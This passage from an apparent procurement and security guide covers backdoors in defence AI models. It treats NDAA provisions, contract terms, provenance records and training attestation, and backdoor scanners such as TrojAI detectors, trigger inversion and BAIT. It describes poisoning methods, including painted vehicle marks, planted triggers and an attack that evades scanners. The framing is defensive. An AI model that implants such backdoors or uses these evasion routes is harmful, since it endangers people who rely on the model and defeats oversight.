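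Section 1513 will eventually affect contracts directly, because the Secretary of Defense must amend the DFARS, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits against any slowing of AI development. A programme should not wait for the result, because such rules can take years. The framework must build on the department's existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, which began with a 2020 law and was not final until autumn 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes.

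The ban in section 1532 gives every defence contractor a legal reason to find out where its base model came from. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, it covers AI developed by DeepSeek, by the Chinese firm High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds a stake of at least 20% in. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a defence contract unless the Secretary grants a waiver. For other companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance, and the ban on contractors applies only if he issues it. The Congressional Research Service describes the ban more broadly, as also covering systems from those four countries. Contractors must investigate a model's origins and ownership, according to the law firm Freshfields, but they cannot do so if they know only the base model's file name.

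Section 1533 comes closest to meeting the needs of someone accepting a model. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the framework to include testing procedures and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. However, assessments are mandatory only for "major" systems, which have at least 500 users in the department each year and are connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A vehicle classifier used by 60 drone operators would not require assessment, even if its errors could get people killed.

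The law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the June policy, the June status update or the August report, and the update and report go to congressional committees. Readers therefore can't tell from the lack of a public copy, or from the dates in the law, whether the department met its deadlines. A contracting officer should ask the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the new assessment team, which policy is in force and cite that version in the contract.

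None of the four sections gives the government a right to receive or retrain on a contractor's data.

### What the 2027 act may add

The act for fiscal year 2027 could change the starting point for negotiations. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Goodlander, 2026), submitted to the House Armed Services Committee, would make government-purpose rights the default for any technical data, software or software documentation delivered under a defence contract. A contractor that wanted to grant narrower rights would need clear and convincing evidence, including records of its private funding. Without those records, the default would apply. The committee adopted the amendment over its chairman's objections, according to *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (Federal News Network, 2026).

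In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found a similar default in both chambers' bills, but the Senate version applied only to noncommercial products and services. If the vehicle classifier counts as commercial, the two versions would have opposite effects on it. Field also lists a proposed DFARS change to prevent companies from using government data to train commercial models, which would matter if the contractor improved its classifier with the army's footage.

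The default would give limited help with backdoors. It applies only to what the contractor delivers, so it wouldn't help the government with the training images unless the contract required their delivery. The amendment also doesn't mention weights, and a contractor could still argue that they are neither software nor technical data. It would apply only to solicitations issued, or noncompetitive awards made, after the act became law.

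The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would also create a programme to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in procurement. This could help one programme office learn that another had found a backdoor in the same base model. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform Making It* reports that Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman, doubted that major right-to-repair provisions would survive negotiations with the Senate. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that on 3 December the parties were still negotiating and had not released a final text. For now, a buyer has to put the rights it needs in the contract.

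### Terms for the vehicle classifier

A lawyer would need to turn these terms into contract language, but they cover the main points for the drone purchase.

1. At least 60 days before the acceptance decision, the contractor delivers all the images and labels it used, each labeller's separate answers, the training code, settings and logs, and the network definition.
2. It delivers the weights of the base model as downloaded, of the adapted model and of the version for the drone, with a hash of each recorded when it was made.
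3. It names the base model's publisher, version, source and licence, confirms that section 1532 does not forbid its use, and states what it does not know about the model's training.
4. Whatever the legal category of the weights, the government may copy, run, test, reverse engineer, modify and retrain the model on any number of its machines. It may hire other companies to do so under a duty of secrecy, but not to make a commercial product.
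5. The contractor puts matching terms in its agreement with the data vendor before it buys any images.
6. Government staff rebuild the model from the delivered material. The government withholds an agreed part of the price until the rebuilt model comes within one percentage point of the original's accuracy.
7. The government keeps its own test images and does not show them to the contractor.
8. If a mark or object that has nothing to do with a vehicle's type reproducibly changes how the model labels it, the model does not meet the contract, even if its overall accuracy is high enough. This applies whenever the government discovers the fault.
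9. Anything the contractor may withhold goes into escrow, and the contractor keeps its own records for as long as the model is in service.
10. The same terms apply to every update, and the contractor may not train other products on government footage without written permission.

The eighth term makes the absence of a backdoor a contract requirement, which addresses the weakness in the latent-defect argument. A contractor may resist this term because honestly trained models also have similar faults. The parties could limit the term to failures above an agreed rate on an agreed range of images. They could also require the contractor to repair the model, whether or not anyone sabotaged it, so that they would not have to settle that question.

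If the full list costs too much, the programme office should keep the second, third and fourth terms. The files are small, the contractor already has most of the information, and together they allow the government to scan the model and compare its versions. The labelled images are likely to cost the most. Without them, the government can still retrain the classifier if it has enough images of its own, but it will find it very hard to learn who planted a trigger.

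## Checking provenance records for data and models

Rights to the training images are of little use if the contractor hands over different images from the ones it trained on. A provenance record shows where data or a model came from, who changed it and when, in a form that a third party can check. A good one lets the government confirm that nobody replaced a file between two points in the supply chain, but not that the file was harmless at the first point.

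### Hashes and signatures

A data vendor that sells 200,000 images can list every file's name and hash in a document called a manifest. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does. An altered image will no longer match its hash in the manifest, and an added image will have no entry there.

The buyer has to get the hash from a safe source, because an intruder who can replace a file on a server can usually replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The vendor keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that manifest. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered manifest.

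The main official advice on using these tools is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends trusted certificate authorities, which confirm that a public key belongs to the organisation it names, and signature methods that would resist attack by a future quantum computer.

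A valid signature does not prove that the signer was honest or that nobody had stolen the key. It is also weak evidence of when the manifest was signed, because the date usually comes from the signer's own computer. The government can easily fix the dating problem by having the vendor send it the manifest's hash on the day the vendor finishes the dataset. A manifest changed in June will not match a hash the government received in March.

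### Logs of labels and edits

Data changes legitimately many times before training, so a single hash taken at the end doesn't record most of its history. NSA recommends that an organisation sign the original data, that whoever revises it sign the revision, and that the history be kept in a ledger that allows only additions. In a typical ledger, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. A firm that controls the whole ledger could still rebuild it from the altered entry onwards. To prevent this, somebody outside the firm should regularly receive the latest hash.

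For the vehicle classifier, a useful log entry would give the image's hash, the labeller's code number, the time and the label. A correction would also give the old label and the reason for the change. An investigator could then see if one person had relabelled 300 tanks as civilian trucks in one evening. The log cannot show which label was right, so somebody still has to look at the images.

Cropping or resizing an image changes its hash, so it no longer matches the vendor's manifest. Someone in the contractor's office could swap images during this step. NSA advises storing each permanently altered version as a new entry with the changes documented. The government can then repeat the changes on the originals with the same software and compare the results. It should do this for all 200,000 images, which a computer can easily process. If 250 of them were false, a random sample of 300 would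 have only a 31% chance of including one.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds base models, datasets, licences and known limitations. It may be most useful after delivery. If researchers find a backdoor in a public base model, a programme office with good bills of materials can quickly search them for every product built on that model.

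The entries in an AI bill of materials are only the supplier's claims unless hashes or signatures support them, and many may be blank. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an automatic tool to produce bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, all with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the required structure, but AI-specific fields, such as limitations and meaningful descriptions, were often weak or missing because the tool could only collect what publishers had written.

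A supplier could therefore satisfy a contract that requires only "an AI bill of materials" with a valid but nearly empty file, so the contract should list the required fields. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces and signs the bill during training and includes hashes of the data, which is better than having someone fill in a form from memory months later.

### Attestation of the training run

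None of these records proves that the contractor trained on the files it signed, but secure hardware can provide evidence of that. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware can sign a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation, and a remote buyer can check the signature.

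Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended attestation to the training of large generative models, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics card. Their system measures the inputs, runs the training inside the protected environment, measures the outputs and has the processor sign the measurements. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the system measures each record as training reads it from the disk, using a hash that gives the same result whatever order the records arrive in. Attestation added less than 11% to the time that common operations took.

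The buyer still has to know what the measurements refer to. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an auditor needs detailed logs containing all the software and data. Someone also has to read the training code, because it could add triggers to images as it loads them, and the hardware would correctly attest that this code had run.

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host machine's software but does not physically tamper with the hardware. A dishonest contractor that trains the classifier in its own building can easily tamper with it. Training in a commercial data centre would keep the contractor away from the hardware, but the government would then have to trust the data centre's staff. Training across several machines adds a difficulty that *Atlas* (2025), a framework for provenance records, left to future work, but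 a small image classifier can be trained on one machine.

### From the photograph to the drone

| Stage | Record | Substitution it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to data vendor | Signed details of each image's origin and edits | An image that somebody altered without recording it | A marked vehicle that really stood in front of the camera |
| Labelling | The labeller's signature on each label | A label that somebody else changed | A false label from the labeller |
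| Vendor to contractor | Signed manifest of images and labels | Swapped, added or missing files | Anything wrong before the vendor signed |
| Base model download | Publisher's signature on the weights | A tampered copy or an impostor's model | A backdoor that the publisher added or inherited |
| Training | Attestation of the code, data, starting weights and result | Undeclared images, another base model or edited weights | Poison in the declared images or code |
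| Conversion for the drone | Hashes of the input and output, and the government's own conversion | A field version made from other weights | A backdoor already in the adapted model |
| Loading on the drone | A signature check at every start | A replacement file | A change in memory, or a file signed with a stolen key |

To check the chain of records, an official must compare their hashes as well as verify the seven signatures. The dataset hash in the vendor's signed manifest must match the one in the training attestation, or a documented series of edits must connect the two datasets. Likewise, the adapted weights in the attestation must be the input to the conversion. If the contractor trained on a second, poisoned dataset and obtained a valid attestation for it, the vendor's signature and the attestation would both be genuine, and only comparing the two dataset hashes would expose the substitution.

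### Poisoned data with perfect records

The most serious limit of a provenance record is that it can show that data has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the data was clean at that moment. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026, warns that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication.

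An adversary might not need to tamper with any files. ExecutiveGov relays an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an enemy changes how its vehicles look in the images used to train a targeting system. Suppose an adversary knows that drones film a certain depot and paints a particular mark on civilian trucks there. An honest vendor buys the footage, honest staff correctly label the trucks as civilian, and the classifier may learn to associate the mark with civilian vehicles. The data would pass every check in the table because nobody replaced anything or lied. The attack is probably less reliable than one with false labels, since the network can already recognise a truck by its shape and is less likely to learn the mark.

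More security of the ordinary kind would not help either. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, access controls and encryption do not adequately address poisoned training data, which needs filtering, or backdoors in neural networks, which need new protections. (A later section covers the statistical screening of data.)

A complete chain of provenance records still narrows the search for the source of a backdoor. If the vehicle classifier fails on a marked tank and every record checks out, investigators can stop looking for a substituted file and concentrate on the original images, the labellers, the training code and the base model's publisher. Without the chain, they would have to suspect everyone who had handled any of the files.

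### Proving which data trained a model

Researchers have also tried to prove what data a model was trained on without relying on secure hardware. In an early method, proof of learning, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the training steps and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. Because the results do not have to match exactly, there is room for cheating. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a developer can construct a second training history that passes the check but lists different data, the same model appears both to have been trained on certain examples and not to have been trained on them.

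*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The paper's method relies on a model's tendency to temporarily fit the examples it has just seen unusually well. If the developer claims to have saved a version of the model just after training on a particular batch, that version should do slightly better on that batch than on other data. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use. The method caught all the attacks known at the time, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that it does not apply when the developer can't know all the data before training starts, as in reinforcement learning.

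The method is also poor at detecting extra data, which is a worse weakness for a buyer worried about backdoors. A model trained on every declared image will show the expected signs even if it was also trained on 250 undeclared ones. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system meant to detect such additions. For every training update, it records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after in a signed chain. It then repeats a random share of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change in the weights.

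The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the main large-scale tests, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected nearly all attacks that added enough data to matter, even when only 1% of updates were repeated. However, the tampering in those tests was spread evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated and only repetition can expose the cheating, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is 1 − 0.99^*k*. The chance is 92% for 250 false updates but less than 10% for ten. A buyer worried about concentrated tampering should ask for a higher repetition rate.

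The verifier needs the full starting weights, so the vehicle classifier's certificate would begin with the public base model and would not show how the publisher trained that model. The practical version of the system also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program that does the checking on the developer's own machine, but a state might well be able to do so.

Zero-knowledge proofs provide a stronger basis for checking provenance. The developer attaches a mathematical proof that it carried out a specified computation, and the verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the private data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer uses an example outside the approved set, skips an update or changes the settings. The proof can still pass if an approved example is poisoned.

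The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning a language model with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. This fine-tuning method already saves computation by adjusting only a small add-on to the model. At four minutes a step, a run of 5,000 steps would need about two weeks of proving for roughly 20 minutes of training.

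The vehicle classifier is much smaller. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that took less than a second to prove each update to a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion, a network with 25 million weights might need up to 2.5 seconds per update, or about 42 hours for 60,000 updates. That is feasible, although the time would also depend on the network's design, and nobody appears to sell such proofs to armed forces as a routine service. Since the government is buying the images and code anyway, repeating the training itself would be simpler. Proofs make more sense when the supplier refuses to release its data.

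### What the agencies ask of suppliers

The 2025 guidance is advisory, so a contract has to make it binding. NSA calls it critically relevant to the Defense Department, national security systems and defence suppliers. The guidance recommends that buyers check third-party data before taking it in, sign it at that point, and abort training if the database fails its certificate check. For data collected from the web, it suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. That would be hard for military vehicles, since a new tank may appear in only a handful of original photographs.

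The guidance also says buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". Because of the word "known", an honest vendor could sign the certificate for a dataset whose poisoning nobody had yet discovered. The certificate would still discourage a vendor from selling data it has been warned about, and might help the government in a later dispute.

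The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. This now looks doubtful for language models, because Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor in one. It might still help with an image classifier.

The 2026 NCSC-NZ guidance goes further on models, advising organisations to require an AI bill of materials and keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the components and instructions so that the user can build the final model and compare its hash. It states that earlier joint reporting confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. If this refers to the 2025 guidance, the claim seems too strong, because the 2025 text calls web poisoning a viable threat, based on researchers' investigations.

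### A product with an undisclosed base model

In March 2026, the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, and presented it as evidence of its own research. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer discovered this within hours by intercepting the product's network traffic, which contained the base model's identifier.

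Cursor then confirmed the origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a vice-president, Lee Robinson, said about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different measure. Neither figure helps much in judging risk, because a backdoor can partly survive further training, as the experiment with Swedish road signs showed.

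The dispute was about disclosure. The omission shows that a well-funded supplier can launch a product without naming its most important component, but it is not evidence of sabotage. It was discovered only because the supplier was careless with an identifier. A classifier that runs on a drone may send no traffic for anyone to intercept. Government specialists could compare its weights with those of well-known public models, though heavy retraining would make the resemblance harder to see.

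A provenance record also needs more than the name of the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* identifies Kimi as the base of the later Composer 2.5 but lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

### How much country of origin tells the buyer

A hostile government may be able to pressure a company under its control into adding a backdoor or staying silent about one, so it is reasonable to be more suspicious of that company's models. US law already bans some Chinese models. A model's origin is also one of the few facts a buyer can use before testing.

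A model rarely has a single origin. An American contractor might take a European base model, trained on web pages that anyone could edit, and adapt it using images labelled by a firm in a third country. NCSC-NZ also mentions the risk that ownership will change after the contract. The Atlantic Council's advice to "know your supplier" therefore has to cover every supplier of data and components, not only the company that sold the model.

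Suppose, hypothetically, that a department uses 100 models, ten of them from a rival state, and that the chance of a backdoor is 1% in each of those ten and 0.1% in each of the rest. The expected number of backdoors is 0.1 in the rival state's models and 0.09 in the other 90, so a department that inspected only the rival state's models would miss nearly half of the expected backdoors. Origin is a good way to decide which models to inspect first, but it doesn't justify skipping the others, especially as an adversary that knows they are skipped will look for a way into a trusted supplier.

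### Signs that a record is inadequate

The easiest fault to spot in a provenance record is an omitted base model. If the contractor claims to have trained the network from scratch, the training log should start with accuracy near chance, which is about 10% for ten equally common classes. A network that reaches 80% within the first few minutes almost certainly started from someone else's weights. If the record names a base model, it should give the exact version and hash, because a family name such as "ResNet-50" applies to thousands of different files.

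The dates in a provenance record should match the order of the work. A base model download dated after training began suggests a mistake or a false entry. The record should also cover the time between steps. If the vendor delivered the labels on 3 March and training began on 20 March, it should show where the data was in between and who could change it. Gaps often have innocent causes, such as a server move or an engineer who left, but the government should treat the missing period as unchecked and repeat the affected step if it can.

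Hashes made after delivery are weak evidence of provenance because they show only that the files have not changed since the hashes were made. This is true even of a folder of 200,000 hashes if they all date from the day after the government asked for them. The official should look for an older hash that the contractor did not control, such as one the vendor sent when it finished the dataset.

Some suppliers may also offer a summary in place of a log, such as a statement that two labellers agreed on 98% of the images. In a set of 200,000, that leaves 4,000 disagreements, many times the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the language-model experiments. The official should ask for the individual entries, which a supplier that kept the log can provide in an afternoon, and recalculate the 98% from them.

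## Scanning a delivered model for backdoors

A scanner examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor when the buyer does not know the trigger. It can catch what provenance records miss, such as a mark that was already in the photographs when the vendor signed for them. Most scanners need the model's weights, and some also need ordinary images, so the government can run only those its contract rights allow. None is reliable enough to be the sole basis for accepting or rejecting a military model.

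### How TrojAI tested detectors

Much of the public evidence comes from TrojAI, an intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. It studied a situation close to an acceptance official's, in which a buyer has to decide whether to trust a model built by an outside party. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with billions of weights. Research teams then wrote software, called detectors, to identify the models with trojans.

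The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to one type of model. NIST published some of the models with the correct answers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest on its own servers. Teams submitted software packages that ran on the withheld models without internet access or human help. Reese and colleagues explain that this stopped people from inspecting the models and solving the problem themselves. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might gradually tune its detector to the withheld models, so NIST kept another set in reserve to check for this.

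Each detector estimated the probability that each model had a trojan. The programme first scored these estimates with a measure that harshly penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers to suit it. It later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

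The tests did not cover architecture backdoors, because the programme expected buyers to find those by checking the network definition. A buyer who runs one of these detectors still has to check the definition.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. The scanner's developer collects reference models, some clean and some backdoored. For each layer of each model, the scanner calculates summary figures, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on these figures to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. To check a delivered model, the scanner calculates the same figures, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model is backdoored.

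Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that a backdoor can show up in the last layer of an image classifier, where each class has its own row of weights for calculating its score. If a trigger works on every image, its target class must get the highest score whatever else the image shows, so that class's row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. Their scanner adds up each row and runs a standard test for a single outlier. If nine of the vehicle classifier's ten rows add up to between 40 and 50 and the "civilian truck" row adds up to 90, the truck row deserves a closer look. A backdoor whose trigger works only on images of tanks might not produce such an outlier.

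Comparing whole networks is harder because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them can help. On small networks that read handwritten digits, trained from random starting weights, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting made results worse when the models shared a base model and their units had stayed in place, lowering one result from 0.98 to 0.81.

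For an adapted model, the scanner can subtract the base model's weights and examine only what changed. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier. The vehicle classifier is an adapted model, so the government has another reason to obtain the base model's weights as the contractor downloaded them. However, if the publisher of the base model implanted the backdoor, subtracting the weights may also remove the evidence.

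Weight analysis is fast once the reference models exist. In most rounds, one team's detector took 9 to 50 minutes to score all the models, though an object-detection round took about 34 hours. Most of the effort goes into training the reference models. One experiment with small clothing-recognition networks needed only 20 reference models to reach a ROC-AUC above 0.95, but larger and more varied models need many more.

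The method works best on small models. A large network has far more weights than a simple task requires, so many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. In one test that used the same dataset and type of trigger for every model, detection became less accurate as the models grew, although other differences between the models may have contributed. Compression can also change the weights in ways that look like a backdoor or hide one. The government should therefore scan the vehicle classifier both before and after its conversion for the drone.

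An alarm from weight analysis is only a probability. It gives the tester no trigger to try and the contractor no fault to reproduce.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. To look for a patch that makes the classifier label tanks as civilian trucks, the scanner adds the same patch of random colours to some ordinary images of tanks. It runs the images through the classifier and calculates, for every pixel in the patch, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the "civilian truck" score. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but the scanner keeps the weights fixed and changes the patch. It adjusts the patch slightly and repeats the process many times, with a penalty that keeps the patch small. It then tests the result on images that it did not use in the search.

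For each class, an early method called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class. A large enough patch will change almost any classifier's answer, so the method looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. If nine classes need a patch that covers a fifth of the image and a tenth class needs one that covers only a fiftieth, the tenth class may be the target of a backdoor.

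The search needs the weights, a few ordinary images and a lot of computing. A backdoor may make the model mistake only one particular class for another, so a model with ten classes has 90 pairs to check. At two minutes a pair, a full search would take three hours. K-Arm, a method from the programme, starts on many possibilities and spends most of its time on those where the search is progressing well. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older methods.

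Object detectors give a scanner more possibilities to search, because each image contains many boxes that a trigger could affect. Some older scanners averaged 50 hours per model, when the round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a specialised scanner, finished in a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search to the most promising classes and boxes. It also searched only for polygon-shaped patches, which suits objects that somebody could attach to a vehicle but not a tint across the whole image.

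Even a successful search may not recover the exact trigger. Some backdoors respond only to a precise pattern, and for these ODSCAN often found patches that worked 50% to 70% of the time. Patches that fool honestly trained detectors can also work more than half the time, so the success rate alone may not distinguish a backdoored detector from an honestly trained one. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each box.

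Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, at least in the network's internal representation. It can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger closely resembles ordinary data. Researchers in the programme also built an attack, called GRASP, that got past this kind of search and remained effective. (The next section covers proofs that some backdoors are impossible to find.)

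The method's great advantage for an acceptance official is that it produces a patch government staff can test. They can print it, put it on a tank and film it from the drone.

### Probing internal activations

When a network processes an input, each of its internal units produces a number called an activation. A scanner can record these numbers, or measure how much each part of the input contributes to the answer, and look for patterns that clean models don't show. In one study of language classifiers, a trigger word captured the model's attention whatever the rest of the sentence was about. (Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each word influences the processing of the others.)

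Another team examined software agents that had to cross a simulated landscape without entering lava, and measured how a small change in each part of the scene affected the agent's choice of action. In the report's example, a clean agent reacted against the lava ahead, while a compromised one did not. The detector needed only scenes without the trigger and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It scored 0.98 on a new set of environments without adjustment.

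Høyheim and colleagues used a similar idea to find the backdoor they had planted in their intrusion detector. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the model's classification of each network connection, then grouped connections with similar contributions. The connections classified as benign formed two groups. All 3,233 connections in the smaller group had a maximum "time to live" of 66, whereas normal values ran from 62 to 64. When the researchers gave malicious traffic that value, the share the model detected fell from 91.3% to 5.2%.

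The method found the trigger because about 1% of the data contained it, so it would find nothing in a test set without triggered examples. The government could try it on the contractor's training data, but the poisoned share might be much smaller than 1%. The network was also tiny, with about 10,500 weights, and the researchers had implanted the backdoor themselves using a single synthetic dataset.

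The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, in which a model relies too heavily on quirks of its training data, so an analyst has to recognise that "time to live" is a strange reason to call traffic benign. Somebody who knows armoured vehicles would have to judge whether the vehicle classifier should rely on the colour of a tarpaulin.

### Results by type of model

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in eight rounds.

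| Type of model | Models in the withheld test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models, 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Agents avoiding lava, 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
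| Network-traffic classifiers, 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | 12 | Not reported | 1.00 |

Many of these results are impressive, but detection was easier in the programme because teams usually had dozens or hundreds of labelled models of the same type to learn from. A programme office that buys one vehicle classifier starts with no such models.

In the 2022 object-detection round, which used one dataset and two network designs, trigger inversion and weight analysis both reached 0.96. The 2023 round used more varied data and designs. Trigger inversion still reached 0.93, but weight analysis fell to 0.75, and a version that had scored 0.96 in 2022 scored 0.52, close to chance.

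A buyer also has to choose a scanner before knowing which one will do best. In the February 2021 image-classification round, three teams' trigger-inversion detectors scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same models.

### Detectors that do not transfer

The test team checked for overfitting by comparing detectors' results on the published and withheld models. In the February 2021 round, three consecutive submissions from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, which are a better guide to how it would do on a newly delivered model. The test team found no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the withheld models.

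The team also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One detector that did well on the December 2020 models did poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, although all three rounds involved the same task. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round, so experience with varied models seems to help. Moving from images to language took much more work, and techniques that succeeded in one domain often failed in the other.

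Research outside the programme has similar weaknesses. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including methods that clean data or repair models as well as scanners. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Researchers hardly ever tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they almost never reported the time or memory it needed.

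Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which selected defences did substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than their published results had suggested. A supplier that offers a scan report should therefore state which models it used to measure the scanner's accuracy. A 95% detection rate on networks that classify small images of animals and vehicles is weak evidence of how well the scanner will work on a network that classifies tanks in drone video.

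### Language models and weak triggers

A trigger phrase is harder to search for than an image patch, because a scanner can't adjust words gradually as it can pixels, and there are far too many phrases to try. BAIT, a detector that did very well in TrojAI's language-model tests, searches for the attacker's chosen answer instead. If a model has learned to give a fixed sentence in response to the trigger, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely. BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most likely continuations. If the model assigns one of the resulting sentences an unusually high probability after many unrelated prompts, that sentence is probably an implanted answer.

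BAIT scored a perfect 1.0, but on only 12 withheld models. If six of them had trojans, a detector that misses one trojan in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. By the formula used for the vehicle classifier's 3,000 images, catching all six supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 39%.

The models in that round were also unusually easy to detect. The test team had trained them to link exact phrases to exact answers, and the models often completed the trigger on their own. Given the word "mercury", one would add "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The team later built models that answered a question correctly and then advertised an invented product. The wording of the advertisement varied, so there was no single sentence for a scanner to find.

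The programme tested directly whether weaker triggers are harder to detect. The four best language-model detectors had all scored 1.0 on the original models, but on 12 models with weaker triggers their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A perfect score on strong triggers therefore doesn't guarantee good results on weak ones. The set of 12 is too small to show which of the four detectors is best. If it had six compromised and six clean models, ranking one compromised model below all the clean ones would lower a detector's score from 1.0 to 0.83.

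In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- A trigger draws the model's attention to itself, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much less random.
- A backdoored model tends to reveal the examples that implanted the backdoor. If a user enters only the special markers that normally structure a conversation, the model may reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger.
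- Part of the trigger, or a slightly damaged version, often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments, scores each one against the signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. It also avoids the heavy computation that trigger inversion uses to adjust a patch.

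Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and says it is effective and raises few false alarms. Its announcement gives no figures for either claim, which makes them hard to use in an acceptance decision. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and struggles more with open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

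Reese and colleagues call the largest language models an unsolved security problem and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The good detection results so far come from much smaller models, mostly with simple triggers, so they do not contradict that judgement.

### Why natural trojans cause false alarms

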